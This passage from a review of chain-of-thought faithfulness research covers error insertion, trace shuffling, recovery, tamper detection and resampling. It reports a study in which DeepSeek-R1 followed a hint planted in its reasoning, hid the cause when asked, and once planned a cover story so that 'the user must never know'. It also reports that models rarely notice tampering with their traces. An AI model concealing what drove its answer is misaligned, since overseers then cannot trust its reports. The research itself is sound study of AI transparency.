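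Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing how much each word of the question contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This gives a closer view of how the model uses its input, but they estimate the contributions by masking random sets of words, so they also have to choose a baseline.

Zaman and Srivastava tried to create cases where the right verdict is known. In one task, they gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should then give a higher score to the explanation that fits the copy's own information. Here 0.5 is the chance level:

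| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B, fact checking | Gemma 2 9B, fact checking |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |

No test beat chance across all four tasks and both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Zaman and Srivastava recommend tests that, like paraphrasing, avoid unfamiliar text. The large reversals between Qwen and Gemma suggest that truncation and filler measure something about the individual model as well as the explanation.

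These results assume that the altered information changed how each copy reasons. In an analogy task, the copies often assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, so the edits may have failed. The main results also use explanations that the researchers generated to fit the altered information, and the tests generally scored lower when Qwen wrote its own.

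### Shuffled words still help

Someone who wants to avoid dots and blank spaces might scramble the trace instead. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, show that this leaves much of its benefit in place. One model wrote the reasoning, the researchers changed the order of its words or sentences, and the same or another model then answered with the altered text in front of it. These are the results for one pairing on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam:

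| Text given to the answering model | Accuracy | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.9% | 0% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 57% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 83% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 98% |
| Original reasoning | 84.2% | 100% |

Wang and Wei conclude that the shuffled text helped mostly through its individual words and short groups of neighboring words. To check whether the model was just reading the answer from the text, they removed sentences that announced it, such as "the answer is C", which made little or no difference. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. The benefit also did not come from having any relevant text to read, since Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost none.

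The pattern was similar on hard math problems, where the model had to produce the answer itself, but word order mattered more. For the same pairing, accuracy was 11.8% without reasoning, 36.8% with shuffled words and 72.3% with the original. An equation is presumably harder to infer from shuffled numbers and symbols than a diagnosis is from shuffled medical terms.

Scrambling a trace is therefore only a partial ablation, like changing the names in Li and Janson's sentences. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning raised accuracy from 50% to 84%, a gain of 34.3 points over no reasoning. The gain was 14.6 points over shuffled words and 0.7 over shuffled sentences. A researcher who used only shuffled sentences as the baseline might conclude that the model doesn't use its reasoning, but the 0.7 points measure only how much the order of the sentences helps a model that is given the finished text.

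Even that doesn't show that order is unimportant while a model is writing, because a shuffled trace already contains every intermediate result. In the Huhulian problem, a reader can use "0.072" wherever it appears, but the model that wrote the trace may have needed 0.24 and 0.3 earlier in the trace to produce it.

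## What does an unchanged answer show after an error is inserted?

The trace for the Huhulian problem contains the line 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. Suppose an experimenter changes the result to 0.062 and lets three models continue. They have to write the number themselves, so none can reach 7.2 by picking the nearest option. All three still answer 7.2 percent. The first model worked out the answer from the question and never used the trace. The second used the trace, found that the multiplication was wrong and redid it. The third also used the trace, but took the correct figure from another sentence in it.

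Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that none of the three uses its reasoning, which is true only of the first. Further observations could tell them apart:

| Observation | Ignores the trace | Corrects the error | Uses another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare what the model writes after the wrong line and after the right one | No difference | Doubt, a recalculation or extra steps | Little or no difference |
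| Change every copy of the result to match the error | 7.2 | 7.2, if it redoes the multiplication | 6.2 |
| Hide the question and leave the trace | No answer, or a guess | 7.2 | 7.2 |

None of these checks is conclusive alone. A model may correct an error without writing the correction down, and a model that normally works from the question may use the trace when it has nothing else to work from.

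Recovery means reaching the original or correct answer after an error is inserted. For the second and third models, recovery doesn't prove that the written reasoning did not determine the answer, although *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* treats it as proof.

### Explicit and silent recovery

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied error recovery in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The researchers took correct reasoning traces for math word problems, changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. They checked by hand that the error would produce a wrong answer if the model carried it forward.

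Annotators then read every recovery. In an explicit recovery, the model pointed out the mistake, redid the calculation or wrote the correct value immediately after the wrong one. In a silent recovery, the correct value appeared later with no clear sign of where it came from, sometimes after incoherent text. Yee and colleagues call explicit recoveries faithful and silent ones unfaithful, but they could see only the text, not the computation that produced it.

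Their first experiment compared errors of +1 with errors of +101. These are the results for GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, as a percentage of all traces:

| Model | All recoveries, +1 | All recoveries, +101 | Silent recoveries, +1 | Silent recoveries, +101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 97.8 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.7 | 89.7 | 65.0 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.7 | 79.3 | 29.2 | 72.3 |

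The larger error caused fewer wrong answers in every model. Llama got the answer wrong in 68% of traces after the small error but in only 21% after the large one. This is probably because a large error is easier to detect, since 0.062 is a plausible share and 101.072 is an impossible one. An experimenter who chose a large error to make the test stronger would therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the number.

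Irrelevant damage to the text can have the same effect. In the second experiment, Yee and colleagues replaced ten random non-digit characters in the text before the error. Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 69.6% to 98.6%, and nearly all the recoveries were silent. The replacement characters contain no information about the right value, but Yee and colleagues suggest that they make the model expect mistakes. Telling Claude to notice and fix any mistakes raised recovery only to 76.8%.

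The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much of the trace supported the wrong value. In the Huhulian trace, altering the 24 percent that comes from the question would be a copying error, because the question still gives the right figure. Altering 0.072 only where it first appears would be a calculation error, and altering it where the trace repeats it as well would be a propagated error. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95.0% of copying errors, 78.6% of calculation errors and 26.5% of propagated errors.

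GPT-4 appeared to depend on the altered value in about a fifth of cases with a single calculation error, and in almost three quarters with two matching errors. The comparison isn't exact, because only some traces repeat a value. But the difference is large and hard to explain if the model was ignoring the trace.

Yee and colleagues also found that explicit and silent recoveries responded differently to these changes, and they infer that two distinct mechanisms produce them. In Llama, however, both kinds became more common when the error was larger, so their summary that whatever raises one kind lowers the other is too strong. A single mechanism for detecting errors, combined with different tendencies to comment on them, might also produce these results.

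Inserted errors may not resemble the models' own errors. Yee and colleagues examined 74 flawed traces that GPT-4 wrote on its own, and only seven contained a calculation error that the model then carried forward.

### A wrong trace and a right answer

A reasoning model's reply is separate from its trace, so the reply can be right even when the trace ends with a wrong conclusion. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of four open models. With three versions of DeepSeek-R1, a wrong conclusion in the trace was followed by a correct reply in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. In one case the trace concluded $20 and the reply gave the correct answer, $18. The DeepSeek-R1 models corrected the error within the trace in less than 6% of cases, compared with 42.7% for Qwen3-4B.

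The models might have memorized the answers, or they might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with new, unpublished problems and the second by hiding the question, and the mismatches persisted in both tests. The second result shows that the model can recover the answer from a corrupted trace, but not that it does so when it also has the question.

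Without inserted errors, at most 1.9% of all cases had a wrong trace followed by a right answer. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models rarely correct themselves in ordinary use, but most unedited traces were correct and had no error to recover from. When the smallest R1 model produced a wrong trace on GSM8K, a right answer followed about 11% of the time. That rate is still low, but models mostly make their own errors on problems that are hard for them, while an experimenter can insert an error into an easy one.

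A similar mismatch between reasoning and answer occurs without editing. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found cases where models reached correct answers to competition math problems through illogical steps they never acknowledged.

Silent recoveries are harder to count than wrong answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used a language model to sort 15,336 recoveries into those that ignored the error and those that corrected it. The share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. Two people working from written definitions agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, so the categories are usable. But a reader still can't tell from the text whether a model ignored the error or corrected it silently.

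A model's activations may contain evidence of an error even when its text doesn't. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a trace was correct. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). The classifier scored 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before many of the errors could have occurred, so it may partly be detecting hard problems rather than errors. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to fix the errors.

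### Seven edits to nine reasoning models

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 math, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's own trace at five positions, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits at the cut. The same model then continued each edited trace eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations in total.

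The table shows how much each edit changed the length of the trace, not counting the inserted text. It leaves out Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces became four to seven times as long after every edit, even a harmless one.

| Edit | Intended effect | Change in trace length, range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | Harmless | −0.3% to +14% |
| Paraphrase the whole trace up to the cut | Harmless | −62% to +238% |
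| Insert random characters into the last step | Noise | +6% to +111% |
| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | Noise | +53% to +665% |
| Add a wrong step | Misleading | +9% to +32% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | Misleading | +11% to +66% |
| Replace the last step with the start of unrelated reasoning | Misleading | +21% to +146% |

Von Recum and colleagues count a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reach the right answer. Most of the models were close to perfect by this measure. Larger models were more robust, and edits near the start of the trace reduced robustness more. When a wrong step appeared 30% of the way through the trace for a logic problem, eight of the models still answered correctly 94% to 100% of the time, while the smallest did so 63% of the time. Even after five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph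 of the model's own reasoning, QwQ-32B was right 99.1% of the time.

These models evidently responded to the edits. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model check the 20 sentences after each edit for doubt about the earlier reasoning, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose right after most of the edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The rise was largest after noise and misleading text.

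Some of this doubt was a reaction to unfamiliar text rather than to an error. After a correct step from another model, one model wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. The same outside model wrote the correct and wrong steps, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of the error. In eight of the nine models, the wrong step lengthened the trace by 3 to 18 percentage points more than the correct step did. This is good evidence that the content of the step affected what the model wrote next, even when the answer stayed the same.

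### Why did paraphrasing do the most consistent harm?

Paraphrasing kept the meaning of the trace, but it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including inserting wrong steps or false facts. It also reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt to about half the normal level, with 0.068 in the paraphrased text and 0.076 in what the models wrote afterwards. Traces became shorter in seven of the nine models.

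Von Recum and colleagues' explanation is that the paraphrase removes phrases such as "let me check", so the model continues in the same confident style and checks its work less. In Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test, a drop in accuracy would have suggested that the wording carried hidden information, but here the wording seems to have mattered for a reason any reader can see.

The drop may have other causes. The paraphrase replaced the entire trace up to the cut, whereas the other edits changed only one step, so the amount of replaced text may matter as well as its style. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. Another model rated 98% of sampled science paraphrases as equivalent to the original, but only 93% in math and 92% in logic.

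If a lack of doubt causes the harm, adding doubt should reduce it. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on the logic problems by adding "Wait" after each edit. The share of problems on which the models were robust rose by 3.0 percentage points after an early paraphrase and by 0.2 after a late one. After wrong steps, the gain was less than one point, though there was little room for improvement. "Wait" helped most clearly after the start of unrelated reasoning, adding 20.5 points at the earliest position. Doubt therefore seems to help a model return to the problem, but there is weaker evidence that it is central to correcting errors.

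*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) gives some further support for the role of doubt. In four models, inserting expressions of uncertainty steered the reasoning away from errors. Without these insertions, the models seldom corrected themselves, and they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the location of the error.

### The effect of testing only solved problems

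Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so that they could attribute any wrong answers to the edits. This precaution is sensible, but it also selects the problems on which recovery should be easiest. A model that can solve a problem from the beginning can usually solve it again from the middle, whether or not it used the damaged step the first time. The high scores show that one bad step seldom stops a model from solving a problem within its ability, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the original answer depended on the original step.

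The selection also affects the comparison between models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to be able to solve every problem, so the whole set was probably easy for a model with 32 billion. Larger models may have recovered more often because they are better at handling errors, or because the problems were easier for them.

We also can't be completely sure that the edits caused the measured effect, because the robustness score, like the AOC, doesn't subtract the ordinary variation between attempts. This matters most for the smallest model.

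*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* shows that difficulty can matter a lot even among problems a model solves. The researchers altered one step in reasoning traces from the model Gemma 2 9B that had led to correct answers. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively. The edits were numerical on GSM8K and verbal on the other two, but the pattern held when the researchers used the same type of edit. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the hardest arithmetic. A researcher who tested only GSM8K might have concluded that Gemma doesn't use its reasoning.

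### Redundant steps

Recovery can also be easy because the trace contains the same information several times, as with the third model at the start. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which steps matter in the math traces of five reasoning models. They changed one step at a time and left all the others in place, including later ones. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average over ten other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on whether the model could give the right answer, which the researchers attribute to redundancy.

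The traces still mattered as a whole, because Nikankin and colleagues analyzed only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without a trace. Removing any one step, however, usually had almost no effect. The same thing happens in a network that passes on the larger of two equal signals, where the output changes only if both signals are removed.

They responded by testing sets of steps. For a question x and a set of steps T from the full trace o, they forced the model to answer five times with only T in front of it. The sufficiency of T is the share of those answers that are correct. This alone would be too easy to satisfy, because the single sentence "The answer is 25" would pass. They therefore added a second measure:

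attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(o)) / (PPL(direct answer) − PPL(o))

PPL is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability given the question. If the perplexity is 2 for the full trace, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for the set of steps, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8. The measure penalizes sets that the model would be unlikely to write, which limits distribution shift.

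Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of steps that scores at least 0.8 on both measures. They first removed steps that gave away the answer, then kept only the shortest opening part of the trace that was still enough. They then removed steps from this part one by one, starting with those that least influenced later steps according to the model's internal signals, and restored any step whose removal took either score below 0.8. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps in the opening part remained, depending on the model and the set of problems.

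They chose deletion because replacing many steps at once would add new text with effects of its own. Deletion still creates a trace the model didn't write, but the results were similar with attainability thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.99, the search kept more steps, apparently because the text would have been unusual for the model without them.

The search finds one sufficient set of sentences, which may not be the set the model used. If two sentences both give 0.072, the search can delete whichever it tries first and then classify the other as essential. It also tests only forced answers, so it can discard a step that mattered by leading the model to write the later ones.

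## Do models follow reasoning they did not write?

von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recover from inserted errors, but a model can check a wrong calculation against the problem. It has nothing to check if the inserted text only tells it to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. Experiments on questions like this, which have no correct answer, show more directly whether a model goes along with reasoning that someone else wrote. The results have differed a lot.

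### Leaving Einstein off the list

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three open reasoning models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." They chose requests whose answers nearly always included one particular item, such as Einstein in this example. They inserted a hint into the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue.

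Each hint was an instruction to leave the item out, with a reason. The plausible reason for omitting Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The extreme reason was always hatred of humans, whatever the list was about. For example, the extreme reason for omitting Coca-Cola was that a human founded it.

The researchers sampled 100 replies per request from each model under each condition, which makes 45,000 replies. They also asked each model afterwards why it had left the item out, and counted how often it disclosed the hint's reason as its own. All figures are percentages:

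| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Disclosed extreme hint | Disclosed plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The hints clearly worked, including in a smaller test with lists of three and eight items. For the larger Qwen model, the reason given for omitting the item made almost no difference, which suggests that the order to omit it caused most of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plausible hints less often than the extreme ones. But the order was more forceful in the extreme hints, with "must" instead of "should" and a final "NO Einstein", so R1 may have been responding to that wording rather than to the hatred.

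When the models explained the omission, they mostly gave reasons unrelated to the hint, such as wanting diverse fields. In one case, R1's new trace referred back to its "personal resentment toward humanity" and contained a plan for a cover story, because "the user must never know". Asking a model whether a piece of text influenced it is evidently unreliable.

The exact disclosure rates are less certain. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, one for every trace with a hint. In more than 5,000 of those traces, the model had listed the item, so it had no omission to explain. If all of these counted as failures to disclose, excluding them would raise R1's disclosure rate for plausible hints from 35% to about 63%. Its rate for extreme hints would rise only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding about extreme hints would still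 hold. In the conversations printed in the paper, the system prompt also told the model that its reasoning was private, which may have encouraged it not to disclose the hint.

### Steering an answer and producing it

Hao and colleagues conclude that the trace is not merely decorative. Their experiment does rule out the possibility that the model ignores its trace entirely. But like the false 20 percent in the Huhulian trace, the hint shows only that inserted text can change the answer. A model that would name Einstein without writing any trace could still follow an instruction to leave him out.

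With q for the question, t for the model's own trace and h for the trace with the hint, the experiment measures

P(Einstein | q, t) − P(Einstein | q, h)

A closer measure of causal use would replace h with t′, another trace that the model might have written itself:

P(Einstein | q, t) − P(Einstein | q, t′)

Without a hint, R1 listed the expected item 99.7% of the time, so swapping one of its own traces for another would hardly ever change the outcome. The difference would be close to zero, compared with 73 points for the extreme hint. (A difference of zero wouldn't prove that the trace is useless either, because nearly every trace may mention Einstein and the answer may copy him from there.)

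Most of the 73 points must be what Li and Janson call spoofing. The hint removed little information, since the model was free to reason about scientists afterwards, but it added an instruction that the model would almost never have written.

One of Hao and colleagues' case studies suggests that an instruction doesn't need to be in the reasoning trace to have the same effect. They told R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of important presidents, placing the instruction in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace. R1 left him out every time, but it attributed the decision to the user, "the assistant" or itself, depending on where the instruction appeared. This is a single example, but it suggests that the main result may have more to do with how models follow instructions than with how they reason.

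### Arguing against a stable preference

Wang and colleagues inserted arguments instead of orders, including the one for blockbuster games in Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning. They first asked a model each of 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as mountains or beaches, in seven wordings. They kept a question only if the model gave the same answer all seven times. That left 652 questions for Opus 4.5.

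They then inserted text into the model's thinking, its answer, or an earlier reply. The altered thinking began a train of thought that leaned toward one option and broke off mid-sentence. The altered answer was about the first 25 words of the model's reply. The altered earlier reply was a complete answer from a previous turn, after which the user asked for a final decision.

Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, says that some of the text was not its own. Resistance means that its final position departs from the one in the inserted text, whether or not it notices anything odd. The 48.6% of cases in which Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference after altered thinking therefore count as resistance. Its balanced detection accuracy in the same test was 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is

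(share of insertions flagged + share of untouched texts accepted) / 2

Opus 4.5's accuracy of 67.6% is the average of the share of insertions it caught and the share of untouched text it correctly left unflagged. It never flagged untouched text, so the second share was 100%, and it must have caught about 35% of the insertions.

Combining these totals with the breakdown that Wang and colleagues report gives roughly the following picture:

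| | Resisted | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text as foreign | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 was more likely to flag the text if it had resisted, but in half the cases where it resisted, it did not flag the text. The question about tampering came after the answer, so resisting could have helped the model detect the tampering. In one case, the inserted thinking favored saltwater but the model answered freshwater, and when asked, it cited this contradiction as the sign of tampering.

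Whether a model flags reasoning it did not write depends partly on how the experimenter asks. The figures above come from asking for an immediate one-word verdict. In a comparison of wordings, letting Opus 4.5 reason first raised its balanced accuracy from 72% to 96%.

### Why do detection and resistance come apart?

Wang and colleagues varied the style and the direction of the inserted text separately. To change the style, they had other models rephrase it while keeping the argument. To change the direction, they made it argue for or against the option the model already preferred. The table shows how many times each change multiplied the odds of detection and resistance, where 1 means no effect:

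| Model | Detection: foreign style | Detection: opposing preference | Resistance: foreign style | Resistance: opposing preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

If Opus 4.5 flagged 10% of insertions, for example, multiplying the odds by 4.73 would raise that to about 34%, while multiplying them by 1.74 would raise it to only 16%. In the Claude models, style mainly affected detection and conflicting preferences mainly affected resistance. The 1.60 for Opus 4.5 fell to almost exactly 1 in the analysis that Wang and colleagues prefer, which accounts for some questions provoking more resistance than others. In Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, a foreign style had no effect on the detection rate. The other four models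 hardly ever flagged anything.

This pattern makes sense because style is evidence about who wrote a text, whereas a model can return to indie games without considering where the argument for blockbusters came from. Resistance may therefore be ordinary disagreement with the content. Wang and colleagues' definition of resistance also guarantees much of the effect of direction. If the inserted text argues for the model's own preference, the model can "resist" only by abandoning that preference. A model that ignored all inserted text would resist every opposing argument and no supporting one, without recognizing any of the text as foreign.

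Two further results support this reading. Opus 4.5 resisted more on questions where its preference was more consistent, but it detected insertions at about the same rate. On questions about ethics and the model's own values, its resistance to altered thinking rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its detection accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. It tended to treat the inserted text as its own mistake, writing in one case, "No wait, that's overthinking this."

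The cues Opus 4.5 named when it explained its verdicts are harder to interpret. For altered thinking, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, mostly the visible tag that opened the thinking. Wang and colleagues could not write into the model's real, hidden reasoning, so they put the thinking in the visible reply. The 67.6% may therefore not carry over to detection inside a real trace. But the tag can't fully explain the verdicts, because the untouched replies printed for comparison also contain it, and Opus 4.5 accepted untouched replies. Hao and colleagues' results also show that the reasons a model gives for its verdict may not be what produced it.

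### Have newer models been tested?

Models can only partly tell when another model wrote one of their earlier replies. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced a whole assistant turn in a conversation with one written by another model, then asked the model under test to rate how likely it was that someone had tampered with that turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models, with about an 80% chance of rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an untouched one, compared with 66% for GPT-5.2. When the experimenters simply asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. Some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues) likewise found in an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, that models rarely show this ability unprompted.

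Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test of altered thinking on Claude 4.6 and later models, which do not let users write the beginning of the model's reply, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic's own tests found that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to follow inserted text, but there seems to be no public figure for how well newer models detect it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can identify the human or AI author of a text from a single sample, so newer models probably have the stylistic information they would need to detect inserted text.

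Researchers can edit the real traces of open models. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science, math and general knowledge questions. They altered half of the traces and warned the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not reliably above it. In most of the tests on science and general knowledge, the models could not reliably detect that the second half of the trace was missing. Without a warning, their accuracy was no better than chance.

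The models were no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces, so Napa and colleagues conclude that any success came from a general ability to detect reasoning that looks wrong. When told that a trace contained an inserted step, the models found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on general knowledge questions, but the step was unrelated to the problem. They almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step.

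This fits Wang and colleagues' results for open models. As an extreme test, they rewrote the inserted text in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged it 93.2% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 33.3% of the time, but DeepSeek V3 never flagged it in 2,076 trials. Whether inserted text goes unnoticed therefore depends largely on the model, so a researcher can't assume that a result for DeepSeek or Qwen holds for Claude.

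### Why do models follow some insertions and reject others?

Both studies tried to push models away from something they do very reliably. R1 listed the expected item 99.7% of the time, and Opus 4.5 had given the same preference in all seven wordings. The strength of the original tendency therefore doesn't explain why R1 usually changed its response and Opus 4.5 often didn't.

Whether a model follows reasoning it did not write probably depends on the form of the text. Hao and colleagues' hints stated a decision that the model only had to carry out. Wang and colleagues instructed the writer of their altered thinking not to reach a conclusion, and the text stopped partway through a comparison of the options, so the model could decide either way. In 71.5% of the cases where Opus 4.5 resisted altered thinking, it used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection".

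The consequences of following the inserted text also differed. A list of great scientists without Einstein is unusual but still answers the request, and R1 could replace him with Feynman or Turing. On an either-or question, following the text means giving the answer the model doesn't prefer. Following an arithmetic error leads to a wrong answer, but the model can use the original problem to correct the error.

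Some of the gap must also come from the models. The open models in Wang and colleagues' study mostly followed the inserted text without flagging it, much as R1 and the Qwen models did in Hao and colleagues' study. The location of the inserted text also differed. One study put it in real reasoning traces, and the other, for Claude, put it in visible text. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. An obvious start would be to compare how the same model responds to an order and to an unfinished argument for the same option.

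### Controls for inserted text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether inserting an argument into a model's reasoning trace can move the model toward blockbuster games. The model chooses blockbusters in 10% of unedited runs and in 60% of runs with the inserted argument, so the argument seems to raise the rate by 50 percentage points. But the model may also be reacting to the interruption, the unfamiliar style or the extra length.

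A same-direction insertion helps to separate these effects. The researcher inserts an equally long argument for indie games, the answer the model already tends to give. If 20% of the runs now end in blockbusters, inserting an argument can change the answer even when the argument supports it. The 40-point difference between the two insertions is then a better estimate of the effect of the argument's direction.

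Hao and colleagues had untouched traces for comparison but no insertion of this type. They could have inserted "I must include Einstein", or an order to leave out someone who would never make the list, such as Mozart. I doubt that either would account for much of the 92-point drop. But many studies of edited traces report effects of only a few points, and in those studies the control could change the conclusion.

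Untouched traces are still necessary because they show how often the answer changes without an edit and how often the model raises a false alarm. They should go through the same procedure as the edited traces. If the experimenter cuts the edited traces halfway and restarts the model, the untouched ones need the same cut and restart.

Having a model write the insertion is not enough to match its style. Opus 4.5 wrote the standard insertions but still flagged 34% of the altered thinking. When Wang and colleagues included five of its unaltered replies as examples in the request for insertions, detection fell to 6% for altered thinking and from 35% to 0% for altered answers. Resistance also fell, but by less. They also used another model to predict which option each insertion favored and discarded the unclear ones, which guards against rewrites that weaken or reverse the argument.

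Discarding every trial in which the model flags the text would bias the result. Opus 4.5 followed the altered thinking in about 51% of all trials and in about 62% of the trials it didn't flag. The model flags the text more often when it has resisted it, so discarding flagged trials removes too many of the cases in which the insertion failed. It is better to report both figures. The model should also be asked about tampering only after it has answered. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 points, and in one condition it departed from its own unaltered text 12% of the time instead of 1%.

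Even with these controls, the edit is still off-policy, because a model that chooses indie games seven times out of seven would rarely argue for blockbusters in any style.

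## Does resampling the model's own reasoning give a better test?

On-policy resampling avoids off-policy text by having the model write the replacement itself. The experimenter can then compare the answers from runs that contain a given sentence with the answers from runs where the model wrote something different. The question and all the earlier reasoning stay the same, unlike in resample ablation, which takes an activation from a different input.

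### From tokens to sentences

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single tokens. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question. At each position, they took up to ten tokens with at least a 5% chance of appearing there and had the model finish the response 30 times after each one. They then weighted the final answers by the probability of the tokens that led to them, which gave a distribution of answers for every position.

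One question asked for an actress, and the correct answer was Robin Tunney. She remained the most likely answer until token 34, where the model wrote that the actress born on June 19, 1972 was Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara as the answer. Other turning points looked trivial, such as one in a math problem where writing an opening bracket instead of the word "by" changed the most likely answer from $504 to $3,528.

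*Thought Anchors* moved the method to whole sentences, which averaged about 29 tokens in the traces it analyzed. To test a sentence Sᵢ:

1. Keep the question and all the reasoning before Sᵢ.
2. Have the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence, Tᵢ, and ends in an answer.
3. Discard the continuations in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compare the remaining answers with those from 100 continuations that start just after Sᵢ and so contain it.

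For step 3, an embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how close the sentences are in meaning. Pairs with a similarity below 0.8 counted as different. Step 4 requires no extra runs, because the experimenter needs the same ones to test the next sentence.

The counterfactual importance of Sᵢ is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

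importance(Sᵢ) = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a)), summed over all answers a

Here p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a with Sᵢ in place, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. Suppose 60% of runs choose some action with the sentence and 40% choose it without. The importance is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) = −0.162 + 0.243 = 0.081

in units called nats. The number has no sign, so it would also be 0.081 if the sentence had lowered the rate from 60% to 40%. It isn't proportional to percentage points either. A sentence that raises a rare action from 1% to 10% scores 0.071, nearly as much as the 20-point change. And if an answer appears only in the runs without the sentence, the divergence is infinite unless the experimenter adjusts the counts, as in Li and Janson's example of the two-label classifier.

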